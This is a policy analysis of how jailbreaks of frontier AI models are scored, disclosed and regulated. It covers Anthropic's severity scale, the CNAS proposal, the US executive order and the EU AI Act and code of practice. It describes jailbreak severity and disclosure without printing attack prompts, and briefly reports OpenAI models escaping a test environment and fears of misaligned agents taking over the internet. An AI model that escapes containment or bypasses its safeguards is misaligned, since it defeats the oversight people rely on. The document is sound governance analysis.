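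Officials seem to have been more worried about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be worse than a large gap in a weaker model's, because an attacker who widened it would reach more dangerous abilities. The worry was plausible, since UK AISI had needed only days to extend its own jailbreak of Fable 5 to longer tasks. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

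The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. Anthropic's comparison does not rule out that a more determined attacker would have got further with the same technique. However, the company says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic outlined a severity scale when the government lifted the controls, and published a fuller draft in early July. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the company that reported the jailbreak is also helping to write the scale. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (no severity) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

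A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many distinct attacks the technique works for | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
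| Ease of weaponisation: how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. The scorer may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, such as a new flaw in widely used software, and a weakness that will take a long time to fix. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, rated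 CJS-4, and a standard database attack copied from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

Adding scores can hide a danger, which is a good reason to let scorers raise the total. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4. A technique that gave expert help with many attacks, but was hard to use and secret, might score 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. A public trick that slightly helped novices with one kind of attack might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. The scorer could raise the first total but not lower the second.

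This suits a company deciding which report to handle first, because an inflated score wastes only some staff time. It would work less well if a government tied a suspension to a particular level. An official with an open-ended power to raise the score could reach that level in almost any case, and would have nearly as much discretion as the administration had in June. The draft also leaves unclear whether anyone may raise a score of CJS-0 after the scoring has stopped.

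### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time and assumes that no other tool could have done so. The jailbreak is severe because the capability gain is large. If a jailbroken model does the same today, the severity level falls to CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

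This is sensible for deciding what to fix first. But the scale measures added risk against a changing baseline, so the total risk can grow even when scores are low. Scores may also go out of date quickly. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so a jailbreak rated high in June might be rated zero by winter. A law that used the scale would have to set the comparison date and list the tools to compare against.

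The scale would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5 either. In Anthropic's tests, the capability gain from Amazon's technique was about zero, which would make it CJS-0. An official who counted possible access to Mythos-level abilities as part of the gain would have scored it much higher. With the scale, both sides would at least have known they disagreed about capability gain, and they could have run the tests on other models before anyone shut the service down.

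### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. *Unlocks* means how dangerous the forbidden content is, taking into account whether people could already get it elsewhere, so it resembles capability gain. *Universality* resembles breadth but also covers areas other than hacking, such as when a jailbreak also unlocks help with biological weapons. *Diffusion* means how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

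The fourth axis, *depth*, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out alone. This is useful for assessing hacking risk, because breaking into a network usually takes many steps.

CNAS assigns no numbers to its axes and gives no rule for combining them, so two assessors could easily reach different overall verdicts. Its main contribution is a procedure in which the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak, try it on models from other developers, and judge its severity. Depending on that judgement, the response would range from fixing the one jailbreak, through checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. Anthropic published its comparison with other models only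 after the suspension. Under the CNAS procedure, the government would have made that comparison itself before choosing a response.

### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks, so it would grade failures of its own safeguards. Its draft does not cover what happens if another scorer disagrees. Letting developers score first is practical because they know their systems best and can start on a fix immediately. But a developer that advertises its safeguards has a reason to play down a jailbreak. It may also fear that a written record of the danger could later help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit.

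*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that developers grade jailbreaks by different and often secret criteria, so a jailbreak that one company puts in its most serious category may get little attention from another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. Even with those contacts, he says that companies dispute the severity of his findings and set their own timetables for fixing them.

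Outsiders have interests too. A competitor may gain if a rival's model goes offline, and a tester who hopes for a reward may exaggerate. An independent scorer would therefore help developers as well as the public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish severity criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a company's score could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each override in published statistics. Systematically scoring jailbreaks too low would then damage the company's reputation.

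Even before a law exists, several teams could measure how often scorers disagree by independently scoring the same twenty jailbreak reports. If their levels often differed, drafters would know which axis needed better wording. Anthropic's draft contains no such test, so it is hard to say whether the scale meets the first condition of feasibility, that two assessors reach the same verdict.

### Getting a report to the right people

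A scorer can only judge jailbreaks that someone reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. To report one related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed. It was unclear whether the researcher could tell another company that the same technique worked on its model.

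Three other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model would explain step by step how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The suspension led to one improvement, a channel that Anthropic opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone may use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic does not pay for reports, but researchers may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why these terms differ from those of Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, since the risk from weapons is no smaller.

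In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, score them consistently, warn every affected developer at once, and allow publication after a limited time. Conventional software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process, but it works only if developers choose to take part. A legislature could require developers to take part and to answer reports within a set time. This would be easier to enforce than a required level of robustness, because a regulator can check when a developer answered a report.

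### What happened to the older scale for software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that US federal agencies for years used these ratings as the main basis for deadlines to fix flaws. But the ratings did not reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed to the public. One study found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a decision procedure called SSVC.

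The jailbreak scale could have the same weakness. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an AI agent that can change a company's live systems, but the scale's four axes do not measure this difference. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale controlled by the companies it applies to, and would prefer to merge it with work at an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, which has reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so is not neutral, but the concern about company control is reasonable.

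Anthropic called its version of the scale an early draft and asked for comments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported it in August and urged other developers to join the work. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Anthropic had revised it or that a government or another developer had formally adopted it.

### The order of 2 June

A week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), meant to give the government an organised way to examine such models. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered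 model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order contains a capability threshold but no requirement for jailbreak robustness. Even a finished version would have helped officials judge only how capable Mythos was, not how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Ten days later, the government used export controls, a separate power, to stop a model that was already public. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

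The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain which measurements the government would use or how it would report results. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

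Some of the contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks. A person familiar with a briefing on the framework told her that neither condition was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. Critics who want stricter rules and critics who want fewer have both objected to the secrecy.

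### The state of CAISSI

The government body best placed to develop public tests is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the suspension, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's statement is the only public evidence of this finding. Administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

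The centre had still not resumed publication in November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre also had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan, which The Information had reported in October, to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics worry that political staff could change or suppress findings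 to please the industry, while supporters think the centre could gain influence and money. The critics' concern matters more for a legal standard, because a company that fails a test needs to believe that a rival would have failed it too.

### What an unpublished standard can test

The people who use a secret standard can still learn from it. NSA staff can learn whether their benchmark gives stable results, and participating companies can learn whether they can hand over a nearly finished model a month early. But legislators who plan to use the phrase "state of the art" need to know if officials tried and failed to define it, and they cannot examine a secret attempt. The framework is also voluntary, so a company that finds a requirement impossible can stay out, and nobody records that the requirement failed.

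Publishing the hacking tasks in such a standard could help attackers, and developers could train their models on them. As MLCommons does with its jailbreak benchmark, the US government could keep the tasks secret and publish the definition of a covered model, the scoring method, and how often repeated tests give different answers.

The classified part would still need a check from outside the NSA, which both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving that job to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The review would take time and resources, but experts who had not written the test could find its mistakes.

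## Europe's attempt to write standards for requirements already in law

The EU has worked more openly than the US government. The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets general requirements and leaves the detail to others. A standards committee is writing harmonised standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness or university applications. A group of independent experts wrote a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Successive drafts of the code are public, so anyone can see which details the experts tried to include and which they dropped.

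### What the AI Act says about robustness

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares this wording with engineers' use of the same terms. The Act uses "robustness" to mean resistance to accidents, such as errors, faults and unfamiliar conditions, and "cybersecurity" to mean resistance to deliberate attacks. Nolte and colleagues therefore place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, although engineers usually discuss them as a problem of adversarial robustness.

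Even there, jailbreaks are not clearly covered. Article 15's cybersecurity clause concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a customer authorised to use it, so a provider could argue that the clause does not apply. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act counts accidents as cyber threats. Because a certificate under that law can serve as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, providers have to work with two definitions of cybersecurity.

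The required level of resilience is also unclear. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks, with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, perhaps because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over other people's behaviour. They also conclude that the Act does not require complete protection, since it allows an acceptable "residual risk" after a provider has taken precautions. This avoids a duty to prevent every jailbreak, which no developer of a useful general-purpose model knows how to do, but the Act does not specify how much residual risk is acceptable.

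Article 15 also does not specify how to measure robustness. Engineers often measure it as the drop in accuracy when conditions get worse, and the result depends on how they define accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospital scans show a tumour, and a system's only mistakes are missing 5 tumours on clear images and 25 on blurred ones. Its overall accuracy falls only from 99.5% to 97.5%, but the share of tumours it finds falls from 90% to 50%. Nolte and colleagues suggest that researchers study "robustness hacking", in which a provider could choose whichever measure makes its system look best. The Act does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle" either.

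Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models. Their providers must test them adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article does not mention jailbreaks, but recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that cybersecurity protection should consider. Recitals explain the law and guide courts but do not bind them.

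In English, "adequate" could mean a lower level than the "appropriate" of Article 15, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions use one word for both, such as the German *angemessen*. Recital 115 also uses both words in one sentence, apparently with the same meaning. Nolte and colleagues recommend that technical standards settle the question.

### Banned uses in Article 5

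"Unacceptable risk" has a different meaning in discussions of the AI Act than in the Seoul commitments. It refers to the practices banned by Article 5, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character. The legislators judged each practice themselves, so an authority enforcing the ban has to decide whether someone is using a system in a forbidden way, but does not have to estimate the probability of harm or test what a model can do.

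An intolerable-risk threshold requires both a scale and a point on it, and Article 5 has neither. Its list also omits the dangers that the Seoul signatories had in mind, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen. Only the duty in Article 55 to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks covers such dangers, and it sets no level of risk at which a provider must stop. The code of practice therefore had to introduce the threshold.

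### The standards miss their deadline

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it by 30 April 2025. The Commission listed robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, divided the work into several documents, including one on risk management, one on accuracy and robustness, and one on cybersecurity, but finished none of them by the deadline.

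In October 2025, the first draft standard reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. It covered quality management, the procedures a company follows to keep its products in line with the law. A company can have good procedures and still sell a system that fails under attack, so this draft could not settle what Article 15 requires of the system itself. In the same month, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the remaining standards, such as allowing a draft with enough votes at the enquiry stage to skip the final ballot.

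The committee had little to build on. Pouget and Zuhdi cite a study by the Commission's own research centre, which examined eight promising AI standards and rated them all middling or poor for maturity and detail. Companies following existing risk management standards must decide how much risk is acceptable, but the standards give no useful guidance on how to decide. A transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE comes closer to what the Act needs, because it defines five measurable levels of transparency. But it does not specify which level suits which risk, so a company could measure its system's transparency accurately without learning whether it was good enough.

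IEC 61508-3, a 2010 standard for safety-critical software, recommends against using AI in such software. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece and then check the combination, but they cannot do this with a system that learned its behaviour from data. Some standards organisations reached a similar conclusion about the AI Act, suggesting that the EU should not use its product safety framework for requirements that involve "subjective testing".

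### The warning of 2023

Pouget (2023), in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, had predicted much of this four months before the Commission's request. He doubted that effective standards for neural networks, the technology behind most recent AI, were technically possible, because nobody knew how to make them behave reliably or how to test whether they did. In one of his examples, users got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although leading researchers had tried to prevent it. He argued that a standards committee was unlikely to find adequate tests if the best engineers had none.

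He described three possible outcomes. The committee might write weak standards based on flawed tests. It might produce vague or unfinished ones, which would leave assessors and national authorities to decide each case separately, at great expense and with inconsistent results. Or the EU might accept that complex systems could not meet the requirements and set standards strict enough to keep neural networks out of many high-risk uses.

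The outcome so far is closest to unfinished standards. But the EU postponed the duties before authorities had to decide cases without finished standards, so nobody knows whether their decisions would have been as inconsistent as Pouget feared.

The delay does not prove that Pouget was right about technical feasibility, because the schedule might have failed even for an easier subject. The Commission allowed just under two years for the whole set of standards, although Roberts and Ziosi found that a single ISO standard can take longer than that. The committee also spent the first year working from a law whose text was not final. The order of the drafts, with procedures first and performance later, is better evidence for Pouget's view, but one draft is not much to go on. If the finished standard on robustness contains tests and pass marks that laboratories can apply, that will be evidence against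 his view.

### The amendment of July 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. It gave the late standards as a main reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities to enforce the Act. Under its proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or on a fixed date if that came first.

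The amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 sets two fixed dates instead, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Providers of AI for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, have until 2 December 2027, which is 16 months longer than under the original Act. Providers of AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, which is 12 months longer.

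Missing standards were an important reason for the delay, but not the only one. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause in July 2025, and the Commission presented its proposal as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules. It is hard to say how long the delay would have been if the standards had been ready.

The amendment did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models. These had applied since August 2025 without any harmonised standard, and providers relied on the code of practice in the meantime.

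### How the code of practice changed

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The first two drafts were published on 14 November and 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). A third followed in March 2025 and the final text in July, about two months after the Act's deadline. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part, and the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 survey responses.

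The first draft called for "tiers of severity" without saying what they were. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants what the tiers should be and whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming". It also asked how to put "high scientific rigor" into practice and which performance indicator to use for each measure. Respondents had 500 characters for each answer, too few to justify any number they proposed.

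The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published five weeks later, was the most ambitious on thresholds. Each company would have to define a level it considered unacceptable for every systemic risk it identified. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, explains that such a level is appealing because defining it forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. The draft also asked for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible. Companies would follow any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, including on where to set the unacceptable level.

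The same draft proposed numerical targets, called key performance indicators, but most of those for risk tiers measured how complete a company's paperwork was. One was the percentage of risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. Another was the percentage of tiers for which the company had either described safeguards or stated that none existed yet, so a company with no safeguards could score 100% by saying so for every tier.

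In March 2025 the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed these indicators and strengthened the reporting duties instead. It told participants not to expect the indicators in the final version. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, described the draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results. Companies would still decide whether a model posed unacceptable risks. The draft also required them to document procedures for suspending development or deployment if they could not resolve a risk, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

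The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text. The table compares the final text's rules on thresholds with those of the second draft.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier required for each main risk | One at which the risk is unacceptable, possibly before safeguards | At least one that the model has not reached |
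| What the tiers describe | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale of use, or a mixture | Capabilities, with other measures optional |
| Comparison between companies | A fixed, comparable scale where possible | No common scale |
| Numerical targets | Yes, mostly for documentation | None |
| Safety margin | Required when arguing that safeguards make an unacceptable tier acceptable | Required in every decision on whether a risk is acceptable |
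| Risks that every company must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination |

Some of these changes made the code more exact. Companies now have to define tiers by capability, which evaluators can test before release. The safety margin has to allow for specific weaknesses, such as tests that understate what a model can do and users who bypass its safeguards. But the drafters dropped the common scale, which would have let a regulator compare two companies' limits. They may have had little choice. No established scale appeared in the draft after the first survey, so respondents may not have been able to point to one.

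### Measure 4.1

Measure 4.1, the final code's main rule on thresholds, requires companies to set risk tiers that "are defined in terms of model capabilities", "are measurable" and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". Tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

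The company chooses the capability, the test and the score, and then explains why its choices keep the risk acceptable. In the bicycle helmet example, each manufacturer would have to test its helmets against a measurable limit, but could choose whether that limit was 200, 250 or 300 g.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This resembles the Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks, but here the company has to show its reasoning to a regulator.

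The code lets a company update its framework, including its limits, if it records how and why it did so and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The regulator can see such changes, but the code does not prevent them. Anthropic rewrote, clarified or revised its threshold for AI-accelerated research three times between February and July 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right when it says the benefit of this arrangement is that companies must set their limits in advance and cannot adjust them to suit a particular release.

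Measurable tiers also do not require a numerical estimate of risk. Under Measure 3.4, a company may describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. This was probably realistic, given how widely experts' estimates of cyber damage differ, but it means two companies could give the same model different ratings and both comply.

### Resistance to jailbreaks in the code

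The second draft called for companies to describe the conditions under which their safeguards were likely to fail. The third draft added a commitment to consider the robustness of safeguards when analysing risk. Measure 5.1 of the final code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code's examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and retraining the model. Companies must also take into account how they release the model.

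The code's wording is more specific than the AI Act, whose articles do not mention jailbreaks. Its mention of retraining matters most for models with public weights. But the code does not define "sufficiently" or specify the attacker's skill, the number of hours or the success rate that would count as a failure.

The AI Act's duties on frontier models apply to the models themselves, but many of the best defences against jailbreaks are separate classifiers around them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says in its introduction that companies should take account of the surrounding system and software because these can affect how well safeguards work. A regulator can therefore consider the classifiers, although the duty is formally about the model.

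The drafters were much more exact about outside testing. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. A researcher who found a weapons jailbreak under these terms would be better off than one who signed the non-disclosure agreements used in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes. A regulator can also check compliance with a 30-day limit far more easily than it can judge whether a safeguard is sufficiently robust.

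Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law, whereas a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. The third draft of the code called it a possible "bridge" until such a standard exists.

### How companies have filled in the values

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, published in August 2025, shows that a developer can set numerical thresholds under Measure 4.1. A model reaches the cyberattack tier if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it can complete machine learning projects of eight hours or more at the same reliability, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

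The biological tier is defined less directly. METR describes a model that significantly increases a non-expert's chance of making a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. To measure this, it uses three 2025 models whose developers took precautions because the models might have reached that level. Any model with similar scores on biology tests is presumed to be in the tier unless better evidence shows otherwise. Assessors can therefore compare test scores, but the limit depends on three companies' decisions to take precautions rather than on a calculation of harm.

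METR's example also requires that thousands of hours of red-teaming find no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's first classifier trial would have met this requirement, but attackers succeeded in the public challenge that followed, so the result would have depended on which trial the company submitted. METR does not present its values as official. It warns that the safeguards in the example may be insufficient for their tiers and that it has not always explained how to measure them.

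OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, checked company frameworks from autumn 2025 against Measure 4.1. It found that the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were primarily qualitative, with a few exceptions for AI research. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons.

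xAI was the exception. It promised that its model would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that it would be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. These limits are measurable, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet the second. The institute also found that xAI had not linked either number to a particular scenario of harm or to specific safeguards. A company can therefore satisfy the word "measurable" with a number that says little about danger.

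The comparison is not conclusive about the code, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote those versions before July 2025. But Anthropic's July 2026 policy still relies on the phrase "significantly help" in its main threshold for biological weapons. The unredacted documents at the AI Office may contain firmer values, but the public cannot check.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can ask a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

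The Commission started by asking for information. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported on 21 September that the Commission had sent its first formal requests, which covered how providers protect models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the separate requests about training data a necessary first step, but said information requests alone would not enforce the Act.

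The clearest failure in Soares's account is that OpenAI had not submitted a required report, which the Commission acknowledged. The report was meant to cover an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission didn't need a risk threshold to establish that the report was missing. Soares describes no case in which the AI Office had rejected a company's risk tier as too lenient or its safeguards as not robust enough. Seven weeks is a short time for such a case, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the Office could win one.

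The drafters had also not settled how the Act applies to models still in testing, which became an issue in 2026 when several models reached real companies' systems before their developers had put them on the market. The Commission maintains that a provider's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before a model is on the market, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. For example, an order to withdraw a model from sale has little effect if the model is not yet being sold.

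Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested using the code to fill this gap, by checking whether signatories keep their promises to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards. He also wanted regulators to say which measures they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. A specific measure like that would be easier to verify than a general duty to keep risk acceptable.

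Such checks require skilled staff. When the chairs of the code published the final text, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay more for technical experts, as the UK had done for its AI Security Institute. They had assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the limit of 10²⁵ operations within a few years unless the Commission updated it. The Office would then have to judge the private thresholds of many more companies, each with its own scale.

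## Whether law should wait for standards, and which rules can be met

The EU enacted its AI duties before anyone had written the standards, then postponed many of them when the standards were late. Lawmakers elsewhere could instead ask experts to draft a standard first and make the duty binding only if the draft succeeds.

### The argument for drafting first

1. If nobody can meet a legal duty, companies ignore it, officials enforce it arbitrarily, or companies comply only on paper.
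2. Trying to write a standard or a code of practice is a cheap way to find out which duties nobody can meet.
3. Waiting for the draft does less harm than enacting a duty that may prove impossible.
4. Lawmakers should therefore have the draft written before they make the duty binding.

A law against every jailbreak would put almost every developer in breach and leave officials to choose whom to pursue. Vague duties also give officials wide discretion. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted the word "appropriate" 107 times in the safety section of the EU's third draft code and warned that a junior official might end up deciding what the word meant.

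Precise duties can also go wrong if lawmakers write them too early. Dario Amodei says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that under a rigid list of safety requirements, a company may devote 95% of its compliance effort to items that matter little while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but a legislature usually needs much longer to amend a statute.

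Canada's experience suggests that leaving the detail for later can also cause a bill to fail. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left a government department to define that term and most of the duties later. According to Just Security, critics from industry, labour and civil society complained that they could not evaluate rules that did not exist yet, and the bill died in 2025.

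One objection is that a duty nobody can meet today may be achievable by the time it applies, because a legal deadline gives companies a reason to develop what is missing. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a good test of this idea.

Another objection is that if industry dominates the drafting committee, it can declare an inconvenient duty impossible, and outsiders may lack the expertise to object. A company may also support a duty because its rivals would find it harder to meet. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive was proposing the rules, was winning the commercial race. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring drafters to publish the wording they tried and the test that failed, and by paying independent experts to try again.

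The strongest objection to waiting for standards is that serious harm could occur before they are finished. Amodei accepted the case for waiting in 2023 and 2024, when he thought the form of the risks was too unclear for detailed law. Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead, so that later laws could use the evidence. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. His forecast may be wrong, but although drafting a standard costs little money, the delay clearly carries risk.

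In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development eventually, perhaps after further incidents. If nobody has worked out definitions and enforcement by then, he argues, policymakers will adopt a flawed version. This is a good reason to start drafting now, but it also means a legislature may have to act before the drafters finish.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

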